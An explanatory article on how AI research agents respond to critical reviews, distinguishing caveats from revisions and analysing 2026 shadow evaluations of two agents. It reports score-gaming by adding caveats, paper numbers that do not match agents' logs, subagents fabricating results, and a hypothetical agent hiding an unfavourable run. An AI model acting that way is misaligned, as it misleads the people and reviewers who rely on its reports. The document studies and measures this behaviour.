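# How AI agents respond to negative reviews: adding caveats or revising the approach

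## Research agents and the reviews they receive

A research agent is a language model that plans a study, runs the experiments and writes up the results, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It works for hours or days with little human help. Most research agents do computational research, because it needs only data and a computer, and their output usually looks like a conference paper. Before the paper is final, a second copy of the same model, an outside AI reviewing service or a human expert reviews it. If time remains, the agent reads the review and changes its work.

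*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes shadow evaluations, in which agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers and those papers' authors graded the results. AI reviews found many of the real faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by qualifying their claims and kept the approach that the reviews had criticised.

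How an agent responds to a negative review matters to anyone who relies on its work. Suppose a bank asks an agent whether a new way of training its fraud detector beats the old one. The agent compares the two on a small dataset it made up and reports that the new way wins. A reviewer objects that made-up data cannot settle the question. If the agent just adds a caveat that the result holds only for synthetic data, the paper's claim becomes more accurate, but the bank still doesn't know which training method is better for its fraud detector.

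In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers grade 117 agent-written papers. They noticed that the AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. An agent that adds caveats could therefore get a better score from AI reviewers without doing any more research.

### How the work proceeds

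A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To do research, it needs a scaffold, which is the surrounding software that provides its instructions, tools, memory, helper agents and rules for when to continue or stop. Some scaffolds are simple. Zhang and colleagues gave off-the-shelf coding agents little more than a short guideline for each stage of the work. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built six agents, one for each stage from idea to paper outline, which passed their work along as files in a shared folder.

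Research agents all go through much the same stages. An agent chooses a question and turns it into hypotheses, which are claims specific enough for an experiment to disprove. It then plans and runs the experiments, writes a draft, receives a review and writes a new draft.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, documents one such system. The agent starts from an instruction document of about 7,300 words that names no topic. It writes about 15 candidate questions, checks them against earlier work and available data, and picks one. This took between 33 and 72 minutes in the five reported runs. The agent must record its plan before it runs the experiments, and it has twelve hours to produce a draft. A different model then reviews the draft, and the agent has two more hours to respond and submit a final version. The system does not review that version.

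Zhang and colleagues measured how long their agents spent on each stage. Experiments took up most of the time, while self-refinement, in which an agent tries to improve its own idea, experiments or text, took an almost negligible share.

Experiments often end in a null result, in which the effect being tested for did not appear. This can mean that the effect does not exist or that the experiment was too small or too crude to show it. A reviewer has to ask which explanation is right, and the agent can respond by running a better experiment or by admitting in the text that the experiment was small.

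A run of several days produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Many scaffolds handle this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary when the window fills up, but this loses some details. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent mistook a message it had answered before a compaction for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds.

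That slip did no harm, but Trehan and Chopra saw more harmful ones as old material accumulated in long sessions. Their coding agent made up new settings for its experiments instead of looking them up in the plan. Their writing agent drew on recent files and overlooked the early ones, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. A criticism that arrives on the first day of a long run is presumably as likely to be overlooked as any other old text.

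An agent with a crowded context can start a subagent, a second model session that handles one job. The subagent begins with a fresh context and has only the information the main agent gives it. This makes it a natural choice for reviewing, because it has to rely on the paper itself to understand the work, much as an outside reader would.

### Who reviews, what they see and when

The easiest criticism for an agent to get is self-review, in which the same model reviews the agent's work, usually through a subagent. In a typical setup, used by Kirgis and colleagues, the subagent saw only the finished PDF and the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and was told to judge the paper as a qualified referee would. The main agent could request a review whenever it had a draft, and again after every change. A fresh context removes the project's history but doesn't supply knowledge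 that the model lacks, so the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the main agent.

Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to use three external reviewing tools, which are AI review services outside the agent's own system. Two of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and the CMU Paper Reviewer, are free. For the third, refine.ink, each agent got a single credit worth $60. To use the free tools, the agent uploaded its draft through a web browser and collected the review from its own email account. The Stanford tool works from the manuscript alone and returns a list of strengths and weaknesses, with an overall score from 0 to 10 on the scale used by ICLR, another large conference.

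Even a careful reviewer who sees only the manuscript cannot reliably tell whether the reported numbers match what was run, which is a serious limitation when reviewing agents' papers. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the files behind their 117 papers to see whether the results and settings in each paper matched what the agent had run. They found mismatches in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's.

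Some systems therefore let the reviewer see the code and the log, which records all of an agent's steps, messages, code and tool calls. Zhang and colleagues gave a second set of AI reviewers read-only access to each agent's workspace and told them to compare every number in the paper's tables with the stored results. For all three agents, these reviewers gave the papers lower average scores than the Stanford tool had. The two kinds of review used different models, so access to the files may not explain the whole gap.

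Fujimura's reviewer re-runs the study on a copy of the agent's files. It also checks that each plan was written before the results it led to, which can't be confirmed from the manuscript alone. The reviewer is part of the system but comes from a different model family than the agent.

Human experts are the most knowledgeable reviewers, but their reviews usually come last. The graders in the shadow evaluations had spent months on the question the agent was trying to answer, so they could tell quickly whether it had made progress. A thorough review still takes an expert days, however, and these reviews came after the agents had finished, too late to change the papers.

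Trehan and Chopra sought human views earlier, before choosing which four of the agents' ideas to pursue. They wrote to the researchers whose papers the agents had drawn on and asked about the ideas' quality and feasibility. Their system also had a revision agent, which was meant to respond to a failed experiment by revising the idea, revising the hypotheses or asking another language model for advice. This would have tested whether an agent can change direction when told that something is wrong, but the revision agent rarely ran because the humans ended most of the failed experiments themselves.

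The timing of a review largely determines how much work it takes to act on it. Fujimura's system includes a critic, again a different model, that reviews the agent's ideas before the main plan exists. The critic receives the agent's five best candidate questions, with an outline of the method and the closest earlier work for each, but not the agent's scores or its preferred question. At this stage, the agent can act on an objection to the choice of data by rewriting a few paragraphs.

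If the same objection comes after the draft is written, addressing it may require repeating the study, while adding a sentence to the limitations section takes seconds. Fujimura's system allows two experiments at a time, each up to half an hour long, so at most eight full-length experiments fit in the two-hour response period.

### Where review loops came from

Some research tasks have a built-in measure of success. An agent trying to make a small model train faster can measure the speed after every change and keep the changes that help. Open-ended questions have no such measure, and a review is the closest substitute. There are too few human reviewers to provide these reviews, since conferences already struggle to find enough qualified people for the papers that humans write. An AI review costs little and is ready in minutes, and by the time research agents appeared, there was already some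 evidence that models produce better work when they get criticism and a second try.

Much of that evidence dates from 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model with separate prompts to write a draft, criticise it and write a new one. The criticism prompt includes examples that name a specific phrase and a concrete fix, and the rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and criticism. The loop runs for at most four rounds, without further training the model.

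Across seven tasks, the model's refined answers beat its first attempts by about 20 percentage points on average. Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback. When asked to change the opinion in a text from negative to positive or vice versa, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback, and it failed completely without feedback.

Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% of problems solved to 93.1%. The model could not detect its own mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. Other researchers documented this weakness more broadly later that year. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

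In a task like rewriting a text, the wording is the product, so better wording improves the result. In mathematics, the wording reports a calculation, and better wording doesn't fix a wrong calculation. A research agent's paper is closer to the mathematics case.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to agents that act over many steps. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, stores it, and starts the task again with access to its last few reflections. In a text-based simulation of household chores, such as finding a mug and examining it under a desk lamp, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. A simple rule flagged an attempt as going badly if the agent had repeated the same action to no effect or had used more than 30 actions.

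The method depended on a signal of this kind. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests that the agent wrote and ran on its own code, leaving only the reflection, it solved 52%, fewer than without Reflexion. The agent could no longer check which of its programs were correct, and made harmful edits to them.

Reflexion also failed on a simulated shopping site, where the agent had to find products that matched a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials without improvement and concluded that the method could not solve tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration. Open-ended research surely requires both, but the method was tested on 2023 models, which were far weaker than today's.

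Reflexion also reset the environment after every failure, so the agent had to start over whatever it had written in its reflection. A research agent that gets a bad review on day four still has its data, its code and most of a paper, and only a rule in the scaffold would force it to set them aside.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, made automated review part of the research process. The first version, from 2024, started from a code template, such as a simple training run for a small language model, then came up with ideas, ran experiments on them and wrote a full paper. Sakana AI also developed an Automated Reviewer to score the papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, these scores guided selection within that process. Using a review to select papers is much easier than using it to revise them, because a system can use scores to pick the best of ten papers even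 if it doesn't know how to fix any of them.

The second version, in 2025, dropped the templates and searched a branching tree of possible experiments. People chose three of its papers, which its developers submitted to an ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the whole system. It reports that the system's papers improve with newer models and more computing time, as measured by the Automated Reviewer.

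## Telling a caveat from a revision

Caveats alone can raise a paper's review score, so the score does not show whether the agent used the criticism. Determining that requires checking what the agent changed in response to each finding, meaning each separate point of criticism in a review. A caveat changes the wording or scope of a claim but leaves the evidence and method as they were. A revision changes the data, experiment, analysis or method in a way that answers the finding. Occasionally an agent makes a change of direction, replacing its approach or question with another.

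### A scale of responses

In a constructed example, an agent tests a method for reducing a language model's errors. It picks 40 prompts by hand and runs the model on them, first without the method and then with it. Errors fall from 14 to 9, and the agent concludes in its paper that the method works. A reviewer objects that the sample is too small and hand-picked.

The reviewer is right about the size. The error rate fell from 35% to 22.5%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

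(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 40 prompts, the margin is almost 20 points, so the interval runs from about −7 to +32. The method might prevent most of the errors or cause a few more.

The agent can respond in eight ways, listed here from the least change to the most. Each one leaves different traces.

| Response | In the paper | In the code and data | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
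| Ignore | Same claim, same wording | No change | The agent reads the review and moves on, or never opens it |
| Reword | "Reduces errors" becomes "appears to reduce errors" | No change | An edit to one or two sentences |
| Add a limitation | A new sentence admits that the sample is small and hand-picked | No change | An edit to the limitations section |
| Narrow the claim | The title, abstract and conclusion cover only these 40 prompts | No change | Text edits in several sections |
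| Add checks on the same data | The interval appears, with a prompt-by-prompt comparison | A new analysis script, the same 40 prompts | The agent runs the script on stored answers |
| Redesign the experiment | A new sampling method, sample size and error rates | A new prompt set and new answers | Thousands of new model calls |
| Change direction | A different method or question | New experiment code | A decision to drop the method, then a new plan |
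| Stop and report failure | A statement that the study could not show whether the method works | No new results | A decision to stop, with reasons |

Rewording, adding a limitation and narrowing the claim are all caveats. They may make the paper more honest, but they don't change the interval, which still runs from −7 to +32.

Adding checks on the same data is a revision, though a weak one in this case. Because the agent used the same prompts both times, it can count how many errors the method fixed and how many it introduced. The most favourable pattern is five fixed and none introduced. If the method had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and all five would be of the same kind one time in 16, or about 6%, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. So no prompt-by-prompt test of this kind can make the result statistically significant, or show what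 would happen on prompts that the agent did not pick.

A redesigned experiment can answer both halves of the objection. With 2,000 broadly sampled prompts per method and the same error rates, the margin of error shrinks to about 3 points, and the interval runs from roughly 10 to 15 points. But the error rates may differ in the broader sample. If the agent's original prompts happened to suit the method, the gain could shrink or disappear, and the agent would then have a reason to change direction.

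The scale orders responses by how much the agent changes, not by how good the response is. An agent that stops and reports failure serves its readers better than one that runs a large but badly designed second experiment.

Some responses look like revisions, but the files show that the approach hasn't really changed. Suppose the agent runs each of its 40 prompts 50 times. It now has 2,000 answers per method, and it may use n = 2,000 to calculate a margin of error of 3 points. But the answers still come from 40 hand-picked prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on others. A reader could find this problem by checking the prompt list in the code.

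In a worse case, an agent might run the larger experiment, find that the gain disappears, and then keep the old result and add a limitation about sample size. In the paper, this looks like an ordinary caveat, but the log can reveal the omitted run. Zhang and colleagues found papers whose results did not match the agents' files, so a new number should count as a revision only if the log contains the run that produced it.

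The wording of an edit can also be a clue. D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) built *ARIES*, a dataset that links reviewers' comments to authors' edits, and compared real edits with ones GPT-4 wrote for the same comments. GPT-4 reused the reviewer's wording in 48% of cases, compared with 4% for the human authors. GPT-4 is an old model and could not run experiments in this test. Still, when a new limitation repeats the reviewer's sentence, it is worth checking whether anything else changed.

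### When a caveat is enough

A caveat is sometimes the right response. Suppose the agent had tested 2,000 randomly sampled English prompts and claimed that the method works in every language. The evidence would be fine but the claim would be too broad, and limiting the claim to English would solve the problem.

In other cases the missing experiment is impossible or would take too much time or money. If a doctor had to grade every answer, comparing two methods on 2,000 prompts each would require 4,000 gradings, which an agent probably can't arrange. Stating the limitation is useful here. According to *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013), a survey of biomedical papers, stated limitations help readers understand the compromises that a budget forces on a study and reveal departures from the plan that would otherwise be hard to detect. But the agent also has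 to narrow its main claim. If the limitations section mentions a tiny sample while the abstract still says that the method works, anyone who reads only the abstract will be misled. When an agent says an experiment would take too much time or money, it is also worth checking how much of each it had left.

Finally, the reviewer's finding may be minor. If a reviewer disputes the reference answers to two of 2,000 prompts, the measured gain can change by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a footnote is enough.

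A caveat can fully answer a reviewer's objection to the scope of a claim. If the objection is to the evidence for the claim, the agent should revise the work, change direction, or admit that the study did not answer its question.

Some findings, such as "too small and hand-picked", seem to be about both the claim and the evidence. One way to decide is to narrow the claim until the reviewer would have no objections left, and then check whether it still answers the original question. In the example, the narrowed claim is that the model made five fewer errors on these particular 40 prompts. That is true, but it doesn't answer the original question, so the finding is about the evidence and a caveat does not resolve it.

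### Three rates

Three rates summarise how an agent responds to criticism over a whole run or a set of runs:

- Acceptance rate = findings that the agent says it adopts ÷ all findings
- Resolution rate = findings that an independent check judges to be fixed in the new version ÷ all findings
- Rate of changed direction = reviews after which the agent gives up its approach or question ÷ all reviews

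The last rate counts reviews because an agent usually pursues one main approach at a time, however many findings a review contains.

An agent can score differently on acceptance rate, resolution rate and rate of changed direction. Suppose the review of the 40-prompt paper contains ten findings. Nine ask for definitions, references or clearer captions, and the tenth is the objection to the sample. The agent replies that it adopts all ten, so its acceptance rate is 100%. It then makes the nine small edits and adds a sentence about the sample to the limitations section. An independent check finds nine of the ten fixed, which makes the resolution rate 90%. The rate of changed direction is zero, and the paper's main result is as weak as before.

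Similarly, the agents in Fujimura's runs adopted most of a critic's points at the planning stage but never switched to another candidate question.

Two additions make the rates harder to misread. The resolution rate should come with a breakdown by severity, which in this example would show that all nine minor findings were resolved but the one serious finding was not. The rate of changed direction should come with the number of reviews that objected to the approach itself, because a rate of zero is no cause for concern if no review did.

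Measuring whether a problem was resolved requires checking the work again after the response. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that tracked problems in human authors' work from the first report, through the authors' revisions and explanations, to further checks by AI agents and people. Code can run without the problem being fixed. Of 48 results whose code ran successfully, three still needed action from the authors because the outputs were incomplete or did not match the paper.

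### How to code the responses

The rates depend on people labelling, or coding, findings and responses in the same way. A workable procedure has four steps.

The first step is to split the review into findings that each express one concern. *RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the reviewers' own numbering where it existed and otherwise used GPT-5 to divide the text. D'Arcy and colleagues included an unclear comment if they could imagine rewriting it as an item on a to-do list. They left out comments such as "Lacks novelty", which they considered too vague and fundamental for an edit to address. For research agents, it is better to keep fundamental objections, because they are the most likely to call for a change of direction.

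The coders then record the severity of each finding before they see the agent's response. Otherwise they may call a finding minor just because the agent treated it that way. Three levels are probably enough. If true, a critical finding would overturn the main conclusion, a moderate one would weaken part of the paper, and a minor one would leave the conclusions unchanged.

In the third step, two coders label every response without seeing each other's labels. They need both versions of the paper, the code changes, the log and the agent's reply to the reviewer, because the paper alone is not enough. When D'Arcy and colleagues gave a human expert only the comments and the changes to the text, the expert scored 70.7 out of 100 at matching comments to changes, measured against labels made with access to the authors' replies.

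For each finding, the coder picks the response furthest along the scale that the files support. A promise of future work counts as no change. If the agent argues that the reviewer is wrong, the coder labels the finding disputed and notes the reason, since the agent may be right.

Coders should not treat a higher reviewer score as evidence of a revision. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of author reply were associated with score changes at ICLR. Scores tended to be higher after clarifications backed by evidence, but also after replies that simply agreed or disagreed. These are correlations, and the one for simple agreement or disagreement is fairly uncertain, but they suggest that a reply can please a reviewer without containing any work.

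The last step is to measure how well the coders agree, before they discuss their differences. The simple percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of findings the coders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders sort 100 responses into caveats and revisions. Each labels 80 as caveats and 20 as revisions, and they agree on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

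Careful coders can agree more closely. D'Arcy and colleagues matched comments to edits with a kappa of 0.8, although they tested agreement on only 25 comments. Wu and colleagues reached 0.79 in sorting authors' replies by how much the authors had changed. If kappa is much lower, the coders probably understand the labels differently and should clarify the definitions, then code a fresh set of findings.

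### How human authors respond to reviewers

Human authors provide a baseline for judging an agent's rates, and they often answer criticism with words too.

In the largest count, Wu and colleagues matched 75,542 review points on 4,825 ICLR papers with the authors' replies and had GPT-5 label the replies. Authors pointed to a concrete revision for 44.3% of the points and a specific plan for 10.0%. They made a vague promise for 2.7%, defended the paper without changing it for 41.1%, and deflected the criticism for 1.8%. The concrete revisions include new text as well as new experiments, so the share that led to new research must be lower than 44.3%. The figures also rely on what authors wrote in their replies, so they come closer to measuring how often authors accepted criticism than how often they resolved it. They leave out points for which Wu and colleagues found no reply, so authors may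 look more responsive than they were.

D'Arcy and colleagues compared papers before and after review, for 196 comments. Authors addressed 78% of the comments, but they addressed 28% only in the reply to the reviewer, without changing the paper. The annotator could match 43% of the comments to an edit in the text.

What reviewers ask for makes a large difference. In *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, Stephen (2022) coded 1,430 comments on 40 papers in public health, psychology and research integrity. The table combines some of those results with figures from D'Arcy and colleagues.

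| What the reviewer raised | How often the authors changed the paper | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the limitations | 97.3% | Stephen |
| Reword a passage | 93.8% | Stephen |
| A problem with the method | 51.6% | Stephen |
| Run other or additional analyses | 37.2% | Stephen |
| Discuss a related paper | 67% | D'Arcy and colleagues |
| Define a term | 47% | D'Arcy and colleagues |
| Apply the method to another task or dataset | 33% | D'Arcy and colleagues |
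| Compare with another baseline | 32% | D'Arcy and colleagues |

In both studies, authors were least likely to act on requests for new evidence or analysis, agreeing to about a third. Some groups are small, with little more than a dozen comments in a few of D'Arcy and colleagues' rows. Stephen was the only coder and looked only at papers that journals had accepted. The 51.6% for problems with the method may also overstate how often authors addressed those problems, because any change to the manuscript counted, including a reworded sentence.

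Human authors sometimes have little choice but to add a caveat. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare 446 reports of randomised medical trials before and after review. The average number of sentences that acknowledged a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87, while the use of cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" hardly changed. The trial is over by the time a reviewer reads such a report, so the authors can't recruit a larger sample in response, and acknowledging the limitation is often the best they can do.

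Authors' concessions also may not last. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that were later rejected or withdrawn. They compared 446 public resubmissions with the originals. In 217, they saw no change related to the concern. In 153, the authors had mainly changed how they described or discussed it. Only 76, or 17%, changed the methods or procedures such as consent and data access.

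Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. An acceptance rate calculated from the replies alone would have counted them as successes.

The 17% figure probably isn't typical of technical criticism. In most of the 25 histories, only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably expect the next reviewers to overlook it. The sample also excludes the most drastic response, since it leaves out authors who abandoned their projects because of the flag.

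These human rates are a low standard for a research agent. A human team that has to collect new data may need months and has other projects to work on. An agent that studies language models can often draw a new sample and rerun its experiment within hours, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for the caveats that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their agents' papers.

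## Reading a long run: the shadow evaluations of 2026

Kirgis and colleagues gave two research agents six days each, long enough to rerun most of their experiments several times. The agents' logs record what each one did after a bad review and how much time and money it had left. The Princeton-led team published the study in July 2026 and revised it in August; the figures below come from the revised version. Two team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that analysing the logs took more than a hundred hours.

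### How the team set up the runs

The research questions came from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings or know them from training. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided one question, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto provided the other. They worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach and advised on the budgets. At the end, they graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

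Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a virtual machine, web access, credit for renting GPUs (the processors used for AI experiments) and $3,000 of API credit, which paid for its own use of the model. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any moment.

The team told both agents to get criticism from a self-review subagent and the three external reviewing tools, but only one agent used its refine.ink credit.

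The first deadline was 120 hours. Both agents handed in drafts, reported that their self-review was still a "Weak Reject", and listed what they would do with more time. The team gave them another 24 hours to do it, for a total of six days.

People intervened only to extend the deadline, repair a fault in OpenClaw, and ask both agents to rewrite their papers because the prose was impossible to follow. None of these interventions included criticism of the research itself.

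### The two research questions

TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital could give it the records of past patients, including which ones had to return, and the records of new patients, and it would predict which new patients will return. It does this in one step, without training on the hospital's data.

The predictions can get worse if the new patients differ from the old ones, and the hospital would notice only when the outcomes arrived, perhaps months later. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect, without the true outcomes, when TabPFN's accuracy on new data had dropped meaningfully. The alarm also had to stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly, because people soon ignore an alarm that often goes off for no reason.

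The task was harder because the alarm also had to rely on something particular to models like TabPFN, so that the same idea would fail or work less well on an ordinary prediction model. The agent was allowed to look inside TabPFN and use its internal signals.

The other question, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into separate traits, measure each one and control it by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A persona is the set of stable ways a model tends to behave, for example formally or cautiously, and it can affect how the model acts in situations that its training did not cover.

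In one version of this idea, a researcher trains a copy of the model on formal text and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. Adding more or less of this difference should make the model more or less formal. The main alternative is activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. The agent had to produce a method for changing traits through the weights, evidence on whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and at least one test of whether they affect a behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

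### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent started with good ideas. Nguyen noted that its first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had begun with. The agent tested six approaches in small experiments and rejected them all within the first 14 hours.

With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, the agent changed its goal instead of looking for a seventh approach. It set out to write a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for could not exist.

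The agent dropped an approach six times because of its own experiments, all before it had a draft for anyone to review. After it committed to the null result, no review led it to make a change that large.

The engineering went smoothly. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. It then sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject".

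The figure of ten rounds comes from Kirgis and colleagues' timeline of this run. Elsewhere they mention fifteen rounds and dozens of rounds, perhaps because those counts include the other run or the external tools. Whatever the count, the self-review never recommended acceptance, although the Stanford tool was more lenient with early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the paper could pass as honest. The TabPFN agent also produced some new evidence. It repeated its study on a second model for tabular data, and the result appeared to reverse the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Until late in the run, the agent had tested only changes in the data that it had created artificially. It then added experiments on data that had really changed over time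 or between groups.

These additions count as revisions, but they only tested the agent's existing conclusion further. The paper's central weakness was that it claimed no signal could work based on the failure of only six. A second dataset or a second model does not fix this. The agent could have addressed it by trying new signals or dropping the claim.

The agent stopped work three and a half hours before its original deadline. After the extension, it submitted its final draft with two hours left, and its last self-review was "Weak Reject". It had spent $1,235 of its $3,000 in API credit, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, so it had enough left to run the whole project again.

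### The Personas run

The Personas agent settled on an approach even faster. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours without pursuing the other two.

Its planned main claim was that traits carry over to behaviours the agent had not trained for. The agent dropped this claim after an early test produced a null result. It then used much more computing power to show that the null result was solid, and found the same result in several Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights and in Llama 3.

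The paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first blind review. The agent responded with a full revision, running a series of stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for.

Next, the agent tested a rival steering method on three high-end GPUs, with the same training budget as its own. The result overturned the paper's main claim. That claim was presumably that changing the weights controls traits better than steering the activations does, since Africa's review says the final paper concedes that this isn't true when the two methods have equal capacity. An agent that only wanted a better score would have had good reason to skip this comparison or leave it out of the paper.

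The agent then reported that it was finished, with a self-review below "Weak Accept". When it received the extension, it tested a new method for nine hours on the same three GPUs. The test failed decisively, so the agent recorded the result and ended the project, having spent $1,130 of its API credit.

Kirgis and colleagues write that, in both runs, the agents responded to negative feedback by adding caveats and continued in unpromising directions. The claim about caveats is overstated for the Personas run. The agent ran experiments because a reviewer wanted them, and it gave up its main claim because of a test it had chosen to run. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the study, describing both agents as rerunning experiments and adding checks in response to criticism.

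The second half is better supported. Neither agent started over with a different approach after a review, even though each could have handed the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The final Personas paper still used five traits the agent had picked by hand and a measure that counted typical words. Africa observed during the project that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

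There is also evidence in the logs that the agents weren't using caveats to hide weak results. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresented experiments or data and found none in the final papers. Subagents made up or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent caught every one. Both agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

### The experts' grades

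The experts rejected both papers. They used a form modelled on the NeurIPS review, which has four criteria and an overall score.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

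Nguyen mainly objected to the TabPFN paper's reasoning. The agent had tried a few internal signals without success and concluded that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example". Nguyen did not dispute the failed experiments, and knew from experience in the field that those signals don't work. A paper that reported only those failures would have been correct, though not very interesting.

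The agent had also proposed its own alarm, which used only TabPFN's predictions. Nguyen judged it to be either identical to an existing method or a fraction of another. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

Africa found the choice of experiments in the Personas paper bizarre and its prose so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done and found. The agents had already rewritten both papers for readability by then. One caveat makes a claim more accurate, but a paper that collects them over many rounds of review can become unreadable.

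Both experts ticked the box for adequately addressed limitations, and Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty commendable, while adding that it sometimes overstated its limitations. The paper still received the lowest possible overall score. Human reviewers may value stated limitations as AI reviewers do, but for Nguyen they could not make up for a missing contribution.

The form also had a question about what would change the reviewer's mind. Africa would have raised the Personas paper's score for good answers to the questions in the review, for example from the suggested experiments. Nguyen asked for tests of the TabPFN paper's method on more real datasets, but wrote that these would not affect the score unless the paper also offered a genuinely new detection method. The TabPFN paper therefore needed a change of direction, while a revision could have helped the Personas paper.

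### What the agents' own reviewers had found

Kirgis and colleagues compared the experts' core criticisms with the agents' final self-reviews and found that many of them closely matched problems the agents had already identified.

| Paper | Human expert | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Unclear what the method is good for, since it is no better than its rival | The paper measures traits but has no clear positive result on controlling them |
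| Personas | The prose is dense and hedged | One hedged passage of 40 lines argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Personas | The traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Personas | The training data are small, with little justification | Training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful actions is almost true by definition |
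| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not support a general claim | Six failed statistics do not show that internal signals have no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed method already exists | The method is off the shelf and weak, and the result mostly confirms what people expected |
| TabPFN | The validation is insufficient | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods, which is weaker evidence than beating the released code |

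Some of these pairs match more closely than others. For example, the expert and the AI reviewer made different objections about the Personas training data, but the reviewing subagent and Nguyen made almost the same point about the largest problem with the TabPFN paper.

The table covers only the last self-review of each run. By then the TabPFN agent had about two hours left, too little to start a new approach, so a late match is weak evidence that the agent ignored a criticism it could have acted on. Kirgis and colleagues report that AI reviews raised many of the same problems throughout the project, which is stronger evidence. The serious points came in long lists of minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

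Kirgis and colleagues did not count how many findings each agent accepted or fixed, so the study gives no acceptance or resolution rate. It does show roughly how often an agent changed direction, which for the TabPFN agent was zero times in ten rounds.

All of this concerns criticism from AI reviewers, since the agents never saw the experts' reviews. The shadow evaluations cannot show whether an agent would take an objection more seriously or just add another caveat if the objection came from a named expert, or came alone instead of in a long list.

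### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the runs, the team asked twelve people who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what they expected. Nearly all of them were coauthors of the study, and all twelve knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, but two of them put it at 10% or less and one at 95%.

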